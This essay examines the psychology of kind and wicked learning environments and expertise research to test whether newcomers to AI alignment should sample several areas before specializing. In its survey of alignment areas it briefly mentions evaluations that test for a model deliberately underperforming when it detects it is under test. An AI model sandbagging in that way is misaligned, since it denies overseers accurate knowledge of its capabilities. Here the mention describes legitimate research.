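# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments, Early Specialization and Careers in AI Alignment

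## The career question and the argument to be tested

Psychologists who study expertise distinguish between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, what people learn from experience applies in the situations where they later use it, as it does for a chess player. In a wicked one, the learner's information is missing, biased or otherwise mismatched to those situations, so experience can teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms, and the journalist David Epstein popularized them in his 2019 book *Range*, which praises people with broad experience. Software engineers, among others, have since applied the distinction to their own work.

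AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to check that they do. The field is young, they disagree about which approaches will succeed, and results are often hard to check. Newcomers to any field may wonder whether to specialize at once or try several things first, and these conditions make the choice harder in alignment.

### A graduate with five years

A hypothetical 22-year-old graduate with a mathematics degree and some programming experience wants to work on alignment. Neither money nor family will dictate her choice for the next five years, and she is weighing three plans. She could spend most of that time on machine learning engineering (building, training, running and debugging machine learning systems) and turn to alignment once she is good at it. She could start alignment research now, through a fellowship or as a junior member of a team, and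 learn the engineering she needs along the way. Or she could spend six months to a year in each of several areas before settling in one.

She can find advice to support more than one of these. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that many people test their fit by taking a job as a machine learning engineer outside safety. It also mentions exceptionally talented people who moved into safety research from other quantitative fields in less than a year, and says strong software engineers could apply for some research roles right away. The vast majority of research leads, who propose projects and set direction, have a PhD, which could take all of the five years.

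In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees wanted people with deeper technical training, but the skill they found hardest to find was research taste, the ability to tell which research questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. Organizations preferred people who could already work alone because senior staff had little time to supervise. The interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. These findings, which MATS Research presents as a synthesis of impressions, are useful evidence of what gets people hired but much weaker evidence of which training produces good researchers.

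### Alignment research and its areas

Technical work in the field ranges from empirical research on current systems to theoretical research on systems that may not exist yet. The graduate has five main areas to choose from.

- Interpretability researchers try to work out why an AI system does what it does. One approach in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of the field, is to break a model into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and then test whether those components really cause the behaviour.
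- People who work on evaluations build tests of whether a model has a particular capability or tendency. They may test for dangerous knowledge of biology, for instance, or for a tendency to underperform on purpose when the model detects that it is under test.
- Oversight of capable models, or "scalable oversight", deals with cases where people cannot practically check a system's output directly, as *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* defines it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) extends the aim to systems that surpass human expertise. In one method, debate, AI systems argue against each other, in the hope that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. In another, a weaker model supervises a stronger one.
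- Theorists look for properties that a safe system ought to have, and then try to prove theorems about them, design algorithms that have them, or find ways to check for them.
- Governance concerns the laws, standards and institutions around AI. According to MATS Research, the work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefs, and much of the necessary knowledge comes only from direct experience of government. Strictly speaking, governance is a neighbour of alignment research (the *Shallow review* leaves policy out), but entrants often weigh it against the technical areas.

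These areas call for different preparation. Empirical work involves a lot of programming, although 80,000 Hours expects less of it from research leads, who need stronger research taste and theoretical understanding. Theory has fewer jobs and draws on mathematics. The graduate would learn little about engineering from a year in a government office, or about how a legislature works from a year of debugging training runs.

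### Feedback and ground truth

Feedback is the information people get about the results of their actions. A feedback loop is the cycle of acting, seeing the result and adjusting, and its length is the time one cycle takes. The loop may take seconds when the graduate's code crashes but years when she picks a research direction, and she will never see what the direction she turned down would have produced.

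Ground truth is a correct answer known independently of the judgment being tested. If one researcher plants a hidden flaw in a model and a colleague looks for it, they can score the search because the first researcher knows where the flaw is. When the colleague instead proposes an explanation for some behaviour that nobody planted, she has no ground truth and has to use a proxy measure, something measurable that stands in for the outcome she cares about.

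Feedback can be fast and plentiful and still mislead. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the limits of trial and error, describes a software executive who watches error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop issuing the messages, so the dashboard improves, but the software now fails silently and slowly gets worse because people cannot fix problems they do not see. The essay likens this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on ratings from people who can only reward behaviour that looks good to them.

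### The argument

The case for trying several areas first can run as follows:

1. Practice yields reliable expertise only in kind learning environments.
2. In wicked learning environments, breadth beats early depth.
3. Alignment research is a wicked learning environment.
4. So people entering alignment research should sample broadly before they specialize.

Nobody appears to have published these steps together as an argument about alignment careers. Premise 1 comes from the psychology of judgment, premise 2 from research on athletes, musicians and scientists, and premise 3 from essays by people worried about AI.

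Some earlier writing partly anticipates this argument. *Why generalists triumph in a specialized world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended Epstein's work to people who tackle particularly complex problems. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applied the kind and wicked distinction to software in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, but he was writing about operators' mistakes rather than careers. *Book review Range by David Epstein*, on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the link between kind environments and specialization but makes no claim about alignment research. It also questions the book's evidence, which consists of many anecdotes and single studies and no meta-analyses.

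The three claims come from people with different concerns, so they could all be true without the conclusion following. The psychologists behind premise 1 were asking when to trust an expert's intuition. The sport scientists behind premise 2 mostly wanted to know who wins medals. The third claim comes from an essayist who doubts that anyone can verify an AI system's safety.

Premise 1 draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* summarizes their view that intuition is most reliable where feedback is rapid, accurate, repeated and unambiguous. The word "only" makes premise 1 a stronger claim, because theirs is about degrees of reliability. The same paper gives an example of misleading feedback. Selected athletes get coaching, funding and playing time, while rejected athletes often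 lose the chance to show that the selectors were mistaken. Testing premise 1 requires evidence on whether experts' accuracy rises and falls with the quality of their feedback.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. If ten years in a wicked environment fail to produce good judgment, two years in each of five such environments may fail as well. Premise 2 therefore needs its own evidence, which is mixed so far. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers. The very best had practised more disciplines in their early years than those just below them. But much of this evidence comes from sport, where performance measures are objective and standardized, so wicked feedback is unlikely to fully explain this pattern.

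Studies of working scientists point more towards depth. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) analysed 959 researchers' publication records. One standard deviation more prior work in a paper's own subfield was associated with an 8.2% higher score on a field-adjusted citation measure (95% interval 1.9% to 14.9%), while breadth showed no clear association. Citations are also a proxy measure. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) describes a study of mathematicians in which specialists did better when their field was changing fast and generalists did better when it was changing slowly, the reverse of what a popular reading of *Range* would predict.

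On premise 3, Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, that it could be hard to know whether safety research has succeeded in reducing the risk. His argument concerns the field's ultimate goal, and feedback on daily work may be quite different. Software is an example of an occupation that can include both kind and wicked environments. In *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a developer classes computer science as kind because compilers flag errors at once. Brooker considers large, complex systems inherently wicked because they have more possible states than anyone can have seen, and considers security wicked because an attacker is working to make it so. Both views can be right, so the useful evidence for premise 3 is about feedback in each area of alignment research, taken separately.

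The term "wicked problem" can be confused with "wicked learning environment". The *Conclusion* to an online AI safety textbook's material on complex systems calls AI safety a "wicked problem", meaning that it has no once-and-for-all solution and will probably need continuing, coordinated effort. Such a problem can still contain many tasks with quick and accurate feedback, so the label does not establish premise 3.

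The step to the conclusion also has gaps. It holds only if sampling helps the graduate more than it sets her back, and if results about averages or about Nobel laureates apply to someone in her position. It also leaves out another response to wickedness, "deliberately creating kind environments", which Hogarth and his co-authors suggest in a passage that Brooker quotes. The graduate might do better to look for problems with good feedback, or to improve the feedback on her current problem, than to move between areas. The relevant evidence for this step concerns match quality (how well a person's abilities and preferences fit the work), what people lose by switching, and how employers treat people who have moved around.

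### Three meanings of specialization

Premise 2 and the conclusion both depend on the word "specialize", which conflates the age at which a person starts, the share of her time she spends on one discipline, and how narrow her eventual topic is.

Sport research shows the confusion over what early specialization means. Mosher, Fraser-Thomas and Baker (2020), in *What Defines Early Specialization*, collected 129 papers on early specialization and coded their definitions. Participation in a single sport appeared in 73.6% of the papers, intense training in 31.8% and a young age in only 30.2%, while 17.1% gave no explicit definition. Güllich and colleagues describe an early start, a single discipline and intensified practice as parts of one approach to speeding up young people's progress. When these occur together, it is hard to tell which of them matters.

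The graduate is already too old to count as an early specializer by the standards of this research. *Proportions of Early Specializers Varies According to Methods and Skill Level* reports that one model of athletes' development puts the cutoff for "early" at 12, and that there is strong support for the need to specialize eventually. Findings about children who play only tennis provide little direct evidence about whether a 22-year-old should commit to interpretability.

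She has to choose what share of her time to give to one discipline, and Alnor's distinction between specialization and experience is useful here. He compares a postdoc whose five publications are all on heart transplantation with a professor who has 50, half of them on that topic. The postdoc is more specialized, but the professor has five times as many publications on the subject. In nearly a million biomedical papers, a team's experience with the topic was much more strongly associated with citation impact than its specialization was. Whether someone counts as a specialist also depends on the period considered. In one study Alnor reviews, the computer scientists with the largest citation impact worked on diverse topics over their whole careers, but in only one or two fields at any given time.

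Researchers can work on a narrow topic without having a narrow background. Nee and colleagues found that papers became somewhat more focused in topic between 2010 and 2022, while teams grew by an estimated 37%. Over roughly the same period, the breadth of established researchers' own earlier work changed little and, if anything, rose. Five years of engineering would commit the graduate heavily to one discipline but leave her final topic open, since both interpretability and evaluations need engineers.

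How broad a plan looks also depends on who is judging it. In a comment on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a reader objected that the field labels all non-technical work "generalist" when each role is its own specialization. Judging how widely someone has sampled raises the same problem. Many alignment researchers would consider a year each in interpretability, evaluations and oversight broad, while a biologist would see three years of machine learning. The world-class athletes in the review by Güllich and colleagues had played, on average, two other sports over nine years. Moving from interpretability to evaluations might be like moving from swimming to football, or closer to changing position within a football team.

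## What makes a learning environment kind or wicked

Hogarth argued in *Educating Intuition* (2001) that whether people should trust their intuition depends on where they acquired it. By intuition he meant judgments that come with little apparent effort and usually without conscious deliberation. He restated the argument in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002). People learn a great deal without trying to, and the quality of what they learn depends heavily on the feedback they get. In the 2002 version, a kind environment gives them accurate and timely feedback. Without it, they can grow confident in judgments that are quite wrong.

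### The learning setting and the target setting

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the definition more exact by distinguishing the learning setting (L), where a person acquires information, from the target setting (T), where she uses it to make a prediction or a choice. It classifies environments by how the information in the two settings matches. Hogarth and his colleagues argue that people who learn from experience are in effect dealing with two populations, so they can't assume, as statisticians often do, that their sample comes at random from the population they care about.

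Their running example is a personnel manager who has past applicants' test scores and later job performance, and uses the scores to predict how new applicants will perform. L and T can relate in six ways.

| Case | Relation of L and T | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | Identical | Test scores predict performance perfectly. |
| B (kind) | The same apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly. |
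| C (wicked) | L is only a part of T | The company hired nobody who scored below 10, so the manager has never seen how low scorers perform. |
| D (wicked) | T is only a part of L | The local university has lowered its admission standards and top scorers no longer apply, but the manager does not know this. |
| E (wicked) | L and T overlap | Everyone hired had excellent mentors, who raised their performance. |
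| F (wicked) | Nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance. |

In Case C the manager has no evidence about the people she turns away, so she can't tell whether her cutoff is in the right place. In Case D she has plenty of evidence, but some of it is about people who have stopped applying, so she might hold a demanding post open for a top scorer who will never apply.

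People tend to assume that the two settings match. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the assumption is simple and often good enough, and partly because even someone who knows that her experience has gaps may have no clear way to correct for them.

A changing environment will usually be wicked, but the authors make an exception for changes that people can infer from past experience, such as the seasons. So for a fast-moving field, it matters whether the changes follow a pattern that newcomers could learn.

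The 2015 paper calls kind environments a necessary condition for accurate intuitive judgments. This seems to support the first premise of the argument about careers, that practice yields reliable expertise only in kind environments. But the paper also concedes that a very noisy kind environment can allow worse predictions than some wicked ones, such as Case C, which seems to conflict with calling kindness necessary. The claim is also limited to intuition. A manager who realizes that she has never hired a low scorer can think about what she is missing, or hire a few and find out. A kind environment doesn't guarantee good judgment either, since people can still combine good information badly.

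### Actions that create their own evidence

Hogarth introduced wicked environments with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was known for recognizing typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his predictions. His predictions of typhoid were always right, but he was also carrying the disease from patient to patient on his unwashed hands. Thomas thought him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary, the New York cook who had infected the households she worked for.

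Each time the physician felt a patient's tongue, he found a reason to predict typhoid and passed on the bacteria that made the prediction come true. When the patient fell ill, he correctly learned that the patient had typhoid but wrongly concluded that the tongue had shown it. He thought he was learning about patients as they arrived at the hospital, but he only had experience of patients he had touched. A longer career would have brought him more confirmations. To discover his mistake, he needed to examine some patients without touching them, or after washing his hands, and compare the results.

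Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can predict which customers will tip generously and gives them better service. Suppose he is completely wrong, and every customer would tip 18% after attentive service and 12% after ordinary service. The customers he expected to tip generously would then tip 18%, and the others would tip 12%.

| | Attentive service | Ordinary service |
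|---|---|---|
| Customers he expects to tip well | 18% (he sees this) | 12% (he never sees this) |
| Customers he expects to tip badly | 18% (he never sees this) | 12% (he sees this) |

Every night, the customers he favours leave larger tips, as he predicted. He could test himself by giving ordinary service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and attentive service to some of the others. But if his judgment is good, the experiment will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that he has to choose between earning well now and learning something for later, and they doubt that knowing about this dilemma would lead people to choose learning.

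In 1978, they had already built a formal model of how such confidence develops and found that people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. For example, if 70 of 100 applicants would do a job well and a manager uses a worthless test to hire 20 of the 100, on average 14 of the 20 will succeed anyway. If good mentors help three of the other six succeed, the manager sees 17 successes out of 20, or 85%, and credits the test. She never learns that 56 of the applicants she rejected would also have done well.

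People can also give up on something good and never find out that it was good. Psychologists call this the "hot stove" effect. For example, a manager who drops a new process after bad early results never gets the experience that might have changed her mind. The graduate choosing between areas of alignment research could make this mistake while sampling them. If her first interpretability project fails because it was badly chosen, and she leaves the area, she may go on believing she has no talent for it.

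### Difficulty, luck and "wicked problems"

A kind environment can be very hard to master, as chess is. *Kind and Wicked* points out that the term means only that people have a clear way to measure their progress. The waiter's guesses about tips are easy to make, but the feedback on them is wicked.

Luck does not make an environment wicked either. Suppose that an even-money bet in a certain poker position wins 60% of the time. A player who has made the bet 25 times has about a 15% chance of having lost more often than she won, and she may wrongly conclude that it is a bad bet. The standard error of her observed win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is about ten percentage points for 25 bets and about one point for 2,500. So with enough hands she can learn that the bet is good. The personnel manager in Case C could hire 2,500 more people and still know nothing about low scorers. (Poker does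 have some missing data of its own, since a player who folds usually doesn't see what her opponent held.)

Some writers also equate wicked environments with ill-structured domains, in which the same concept looks very different from one case to the next. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay for people in business, gives heart attacks and competitive advantage as examples of such concepts. A quadratic equation, by contrast, works the same way every time. The essay treats the two properties as independent. Someone in a well-structured domain may never see her results, while an investor in an ill-structured one may keep careful records of how her decisions turned out. This seems right as a matter of definition, but in practice the two properties will often occur together, because when cases vary a lot, a learner's past cases are more likely to lack something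 that matters in the next one.

Hogarth used "wicked" to describe the information that a learner gets. The phrase "wicked problem", which some people apply to AI safety, has a different meaning. It comes from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who used it in 1973 for social policy problems that have no agreed formulation. A learning environment can be wicked even when the problem is well defined. The New York physician learned the wrong lesson even though the question of whether a patient has typhoid has a definite answer.

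Confusing wicked problems with wicked learning environments matters for the argument about careers, because people also recommend breadth for wicked problems. In *Teaching “wicked” problems in geography*, Simm, Marvell and Mellor say that researchers and policy-makers need understanding and skills that cross disciplines because the problems themselves do. That may be a good reason for breadth, but it doesn't depend on whether feedback is misleading.

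### Tasks and professions

Hogarth's definition compares the information someone has with how she wants to use it, so it applies more naturally to particular tasks than to whole professions. *Is teaching a wicked game*, a post on an education blog, quotes his contrast between a meteorologist, who soon learns whether her forecasts were accurate, and an emergency room physician. Commoncog quotes Hogarth's explanation that patients with minor problems go back to their own doctors and those with serious ones move to another ward, so emergency staff see what happens in the short term but rarely learn the final outcome.

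An emergency physician can see within minutes whether a treatment eases a patient's breathing, but may never find out whether it was wise to send another patient home. Missing feedback on some decisions does not make all of emergency medicine wicked, let alone medicine as a whole. Commoncog makes the related point that medicine may well have reliable signs of disease even though particular doctors are badly placed to learn them.

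The same experience can also be kind for one purpose and wicked for another. The manager in Case C has good evidence for choosing between two applicants who both scored above 10, but none for deciding whether 10 is the right cutoff. Likewise, an alignment researcher who has debugged a hundred training runs has good reason to trust her hunches about the next similar run, but less reason to trust them about a much more capable model.

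Popular summaries tend to list features of the environment instead of describing the match between the two settings. *Kind and Wicked* lists clear rules and immediate, accurate feedback. The newsletter writer Kevin, in *Kind vs. Wicked Learning Environments*, lists clear feedback, stable rules, representative patterns and complete information. "Representative" comes close to the original idea, but a wicked environment can have the other features. For example, the waiter's job has simple, stable rules, he repeats his predictions many times a night, and he soon learns the exact size of each tip.

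The emphasis on speed comes partly from Hogarth, who asked for "timely" feedback in 2002. The 2015 paper describes kind feedback as accurate and plentiful, and does not mention delay in its six cases. Slow feedback still makes learning harder, because learners get fewer chances to correct themselves and conditions may change in the meantime. But by the 2015 definition, slow feedback alone would not make alignment research wicked. The third premise of the argument about careers needs evidence that the feedback is misleading, or that it leaves out something researchers will need to know later.

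### Overconfidence among chess players

Tournament chess is a standard example of a kind environment. The show notes for an interview with Hogarth on The Science of Success Podcast list it alongside learning to play tennis. Overconfidence also seems hard to maintain in chess. *Overconfidence bubbles*, a post on LessWrong, claims that overconfidence is easy to maintain "if, and only if, it goes untested", and uses chess as its example of a field where bad ideas are soon tested.

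*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for players' opinions of themselves. According to *Unskilled and optimistic*, most earlier studies of self-assessment asked people to rate their performance on a test they had just taken, typically without telling them how others did. People in such studies might overrate themselves simply because they lack information. Tournament players, by contrast, have official Elo ratings, which go up and down with their results and predict how they will score against each other.

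The researchers ran a preregistered survey experiment and a replication with 3,388 players from 22 countries, who averaged 18.8 years of tournament experience. They asked the players for their current official rating, then for the rating that would reflect their true ability. The players also predicted the results of hypothetical ten-game matches against opponents with various ratings.

On average, players knew their official ratings but thought their true ability was 89 points higher. Under the standard Elo formula, a player d points stronger than her opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game. A player who believes she is 89 points better than her rating would therefore expect about 0.63 points per game against an equally rated opponent, or roughly 6.3 points to 3.7 over ten games, when she should expect to tie. Young (2025), in an article for the British Psychological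 Society, reports that about 29% of the players thought their rating was accurate and 14% thought it was too high.

A rating can lag behind the ability of someone who is improving, so some of these players might have been right. The researchers therefore looked up the ratings again. After a year, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top-rated players were accurate on average. This might be because strong players understand their own play better, or because people who judge themselves accurately improve more. The survey data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

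The result is compatible with Hogarth's framework, in which good feedback makes accurate judgment possible without guaranteeing it. But it counts against the more popular idea that good feedback will eventually correct people's opinions of themselves. Feedback in chess may still correct other beliefs well. A player who adopts a bad opening will lose games with it and probably drop it, but she can blame each loss on a lapse and go on thinking she is better than her rating.

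The study had no comparison group of players without ratings, so ratings may reduce overconfidence without removing it. An earlier field survey, *Overconfidence in tournaments* (Park and Santos-Pinto, 2010), hints that information helps. Poker players' forecasts of their relative performance were random guesses with an upward bias. Chess players also overestimated themselves, but their guesses were informed. The two games also differ in how much luck matters, so chess players' better information may not fully explain the difference.

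Other research on feedback gives mixed results. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* states that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can effectively reduce overconfidence, and cites studies of bridge players and weather forecasters. Both groups estimated the chances of particular events, such as rain, and could compare each estimate with what happened. Chess players seldom make explicit forecasts of their own results. This plausibly explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because a published rating is about as direct a measure of playing strength as anyone could get.

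*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 69 residents diagnosed 12 cases. Feedback made no significant difference to how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, residents who got feedback were more underconfident than the others on cases they had diagnosed correctly, and about equally overconfident on cases they had got wrong. Twelve cases are far less practice than 18.8 years of tournaments, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of long practice.

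Overconfidence may be a particular problem for people new to an area. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes work by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, who propose that complete beginners avoid overconfidence but become strikingly overconfident after a little experience. If they are right, the graduate who spends six months in each of several areas could become overconfident in each one. She would do well to get other people's opinions of her work before deciding which area suits her, even in areas that give good feedback.

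## When practice produces reliable judgment

Premise 1, that practice yields reliable expertise only in kind learning environments, comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions proved wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his career looking for ways to get executives to rely more on expert intuition. After several years of joint work, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of the issues that mattered.

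### Firefighters and clinical psychologists

Klein belongs to the tradition of naturalistic decision making, whose researchers study experienced people at work. He and his colleagues found that commanders of firefighting companies usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and looked for another only if they saw a problem they couldn't easily fix. The researchers had expected each commander to compare two options. In a later study by other researchers, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. The researchers took them through particular cases and found that the nurses were using some cues new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

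Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. The book reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical rules. The rules were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read the book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each interview, he felt that he knew the candidate and could predict his performance. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but Kahneman still felt that he knew each candidate.

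The two traditions also judge professionals by different standards. Klein's colleagues compare them with the best people in their field, while Kahneman's compare them with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. An experienced clinician can easily be better than a novice and worse than the formula, so some of the apparent conflict between the findings comes from this difference in standards.

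### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Both men accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. Something in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse recognizes a sick infant much as she notices that a friend looks tired. For her to do this reliably, the environment must have high validity, meaning that the cues she can observe consistently predict the outcomes that matter. She also needs an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

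Kahneman and Klein would trust an experienced commander's hunch that a burning building is about to collapse, because such a building very probably gives some warning. They would not trust a trader's hunch about a stock, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it. They consider the future prices of individual stocks and long-term political events close to unpredictable. In other cases valid cues may exist but people have had no chance to learn them, as when firefighters enter a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding.

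People may not learn even when they have the chance. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn what makes a good player but were still too impressed by players' appearance.

Validity is different from kindness as Hogarth defined it. The past spins of a roulette wheel are a fair sample of its future spins, so the wheel is a kind environment. But a player who has watched 10,000 spins still can't predict the next number, because nothing she can see is correlated with it. Premise 1 therefore omits a condition, which is that people need predictive cues to learn from as well as representative feedback.

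Some of the clearest evidence that validity matters comes from weather forecasting. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. A task's predictability was an excellent guide to the accuracy of its forecasts.

Feedback also matters when predictability stays the same. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe research on managers who estimate demand from past sales. A manager who sells out learns that demand exceeded her stock, but not by how much. Suppose customers want 80, 100 or 120 units in a month, with equal probability, and she stocks 100. She will sell 80, 100 and 100, an average of about 93, when true demand averages 100. If she then cuts her stock to 93, her average sales will fall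 to about 89. Larrick and Feiler report that people underestimate demand in this situation even when they are trained in supply chain management and have incentives to be accurate.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein found no feeling that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a bad guess. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so weak evidence can be very convincing when it is repetitive. People who lack skill are also unlikely to know it. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the validity of the environment it came from and the expert's opportunity to learn that environment.

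Confidence is sometimes a good guide to accuracy. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time, but when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained on 90% of those occasions. A listener would need to know that meteorologists get prompt feedback to realize that their confidence is informative, because a political commentator can sound just as sure.

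### Experts who are good at only part of their job

Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a professional is skilled at some of her tasks but not others, and they believe expertise is usually like this. For example, an auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

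Klein was thinking of people who do the same task in unfamiliar situations, such as a doctor who meets a disease she has never seen. He considers the ability to notice that a case is unusual to be part of real expertise. Kahneman was more worried about people who use their knowledge for a new purpose. For example, a financial analyst who is skilled at judging whether a company will do well may assume that she can also tell whether its stock is underpriced. She gets plenty of feedback on short-term questions, but feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous.

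Larrick and Feiler explain why these two tasks differ so much. Analysts can use earnings, growth and competition to value a company, and they tend to agree on the result. To beat the market, an analyst has to know something the others have missed. Similarly, sports experts can estimate the margin of victory in football games quite well, but they can't predict which teams will do better than those estimates.

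Fractionated expertise makes it harder for the graduate to know which advice to trust. A senior alignment researcher may be very good at judging whether an experiment will fit her budget, but much less reliable about which research agenda will matter in ten years. He may not notice the difference. She could ask him how often he has made each kind of prediction and how he found out whether he was right.

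### Which professions judge well

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists had disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different ones. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had studied fields with more static subject matter, such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, the experts who performed well included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants. Those who performed badly included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

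Shanteau then listed the features of tasks that seemed to separate good performance from bad.

| Experts tend to judge well | Experts tend to judge badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes |
| They judge physical things | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are judging | Experts disagree |
| The problem is more predictable | It is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
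| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | No feedback is available |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The list is useful for spotting tasks where experience may not help, but it doesn't show which features are responsible. Grain inspection has most of the features on the left and clinical psychology has most of those on the right, so comparing them can't separate the effect of feedback from that of predictability. Some features can also change. People can develop better tests and decision aids for a field, but they can't do much about its subject matter being behaviour.

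### Ten thousand hours

The most influential account of how people reach high levels of skill is *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993). Ericsson and colleagues wanted to find the most effective kinds of training, and they chose classical music because its teachers had been improving their methods for centuries. Students at a leading music academy had about an hour a week with their teacher and spent much more time practising alone on what the teacher had set, which the researchers called deliberate practice.

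Ericsson and colleagues asked violinists at three levels of accomplishment to estimate their weekly practice in each year of their musical careers. By age 20, the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, and saw no need to assume differences in innate talent. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that practice might itself reflect ability, since people tend to stop doing what they do badly.

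The journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned the violinists' average into a "10,000-hour rule" in his 2008 book *Outliers*. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reject the rule. They point out that Gladwell counted activities such as public performances as practice and that the research gave no evidence for a magic number. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

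### How much of the difference practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants to test the 1993 claim. They counted any structured activity designed to improve performance as practice. For each field, they calculated the share of the variance in performance that accumulated practice explained, which is the square of the correlation between the two. They corrected their figures in 2018, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) give the new ones in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*.

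| Field | Number of effect sizes (2014) | Variance explained, 2014 | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 12% | 14% |

The overall figure of 14% corresponds to a correlation of 0.38. If practice and performance both follow bell curves, then in a random pair of people, the one who has practised more will perform better about 62% of the time. Practice clearly matters, but it leaves much of the difference in performance unexplained. In one study of a Buenos Aires chess club, the players who had become masters reported practising for between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to reach that level.

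The evidence behind the figure for professions is thin, though the figure looks alarming for anyone who plans to spend five years getting better at a job. The data come from 321 people in computer programming, military flying, football refereeing and insurance sales. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in professions, and that some participants may have started with more knowledge than others. Among the insurance salespeople, the number of cases they had handled predicted sales better than either measure of deliberate practice did. This may mean that ordinary work taught them more, or just that better salespeople got more cases.

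The 2014 analysis also grouped activities by predictability. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in less predictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. These figures predate the correction.

This pattern fits premise 1, but it is a weak test of it. Macnamara and colleagues classified activities by how much the situation can change while a person is acting and by how many actions are possible. Validity, as Kahneman and Klein use the term, concerns whether observable cues predict outcomes. A pilot in an emergency faces a fast-changing situation, but her instruments may still give her reliable cues. Macnamara and colleagues also did not sort activities by feedback quality. And because practice still correlated positively with performance in the least predictable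 group, the result does not support the word "only" in premise 1.

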